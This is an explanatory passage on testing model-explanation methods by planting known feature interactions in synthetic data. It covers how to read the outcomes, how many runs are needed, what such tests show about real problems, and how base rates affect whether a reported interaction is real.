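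Suppose a lender wants to find interactions and tests its method on the four-feature example, with noise of variance 1. A model that learns the rule will have a mean squared error close to 1, while one that misses x2·x3 entirely will have an error of about 2. A faithful explanation of the second model can't show the interaction, so the lender needs more data or a different model. Partial dependence curves for single features would miss the interaction even in a perfect model, and the lender would see this immediately by running them on the rule itself.

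| Method finds it in the rule | Model learned it | Method finds it in the model | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | No | Choose a method whose form can hold the relationship |
| Yes | No | No | The model is at fault |
| Yes | Yes | No | The method fails on this kind of model, perhaps because it uses inputs far from the data |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The method can find a relationship like this one |

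One run isn't enough, because training and noise vary between runs. Even if a method succeeds in all 20 runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%. It also helps to weaken the planted effect step by step until the method no longer finds it. If the method detects only interactions that account for at least 5% of the variance, finding none in the real data doesn't rule out a smaller one.

### What carries over to the real problem

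Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that fails in a simple, controlled setting can't be relied on elsewhere, and that passing proves little. But a method's failure in a test is evidence against using it on a real problem only if the cause of the failure is also present there. Integrated gradients failed Zhang and colleagues' test because of a poor baseline, so the result is a reason to choose baselines carefully rather than abandon the method. Clark and colleagues also acknowledge that a benchmark stricter than the real setting could lead someone to reject a suitable method.

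Recovering a planted relationship shows that the method can find a relationship of that kind and strength, given one type of model and a certain amount of data, but not that the real model has learned one. The real relationship may also have a form that nobody planted, such as an interaction among four features. Planting several plausible forms reduces this risk but can't remove it.

The probability that a finding in the real data is true also depends on how common such relationships are. Suppose a method finds a planted interaction in 90% of runs and reports a false one in 10% of runs where none was planted. If one in five of the feature pairs the analyst tests interacts, a reported interaction is real about 69% of the time. If only one in 50 does, the figure is about 16%, and the analyst should confirm the interaction by changing both features in the real model before reporting it.
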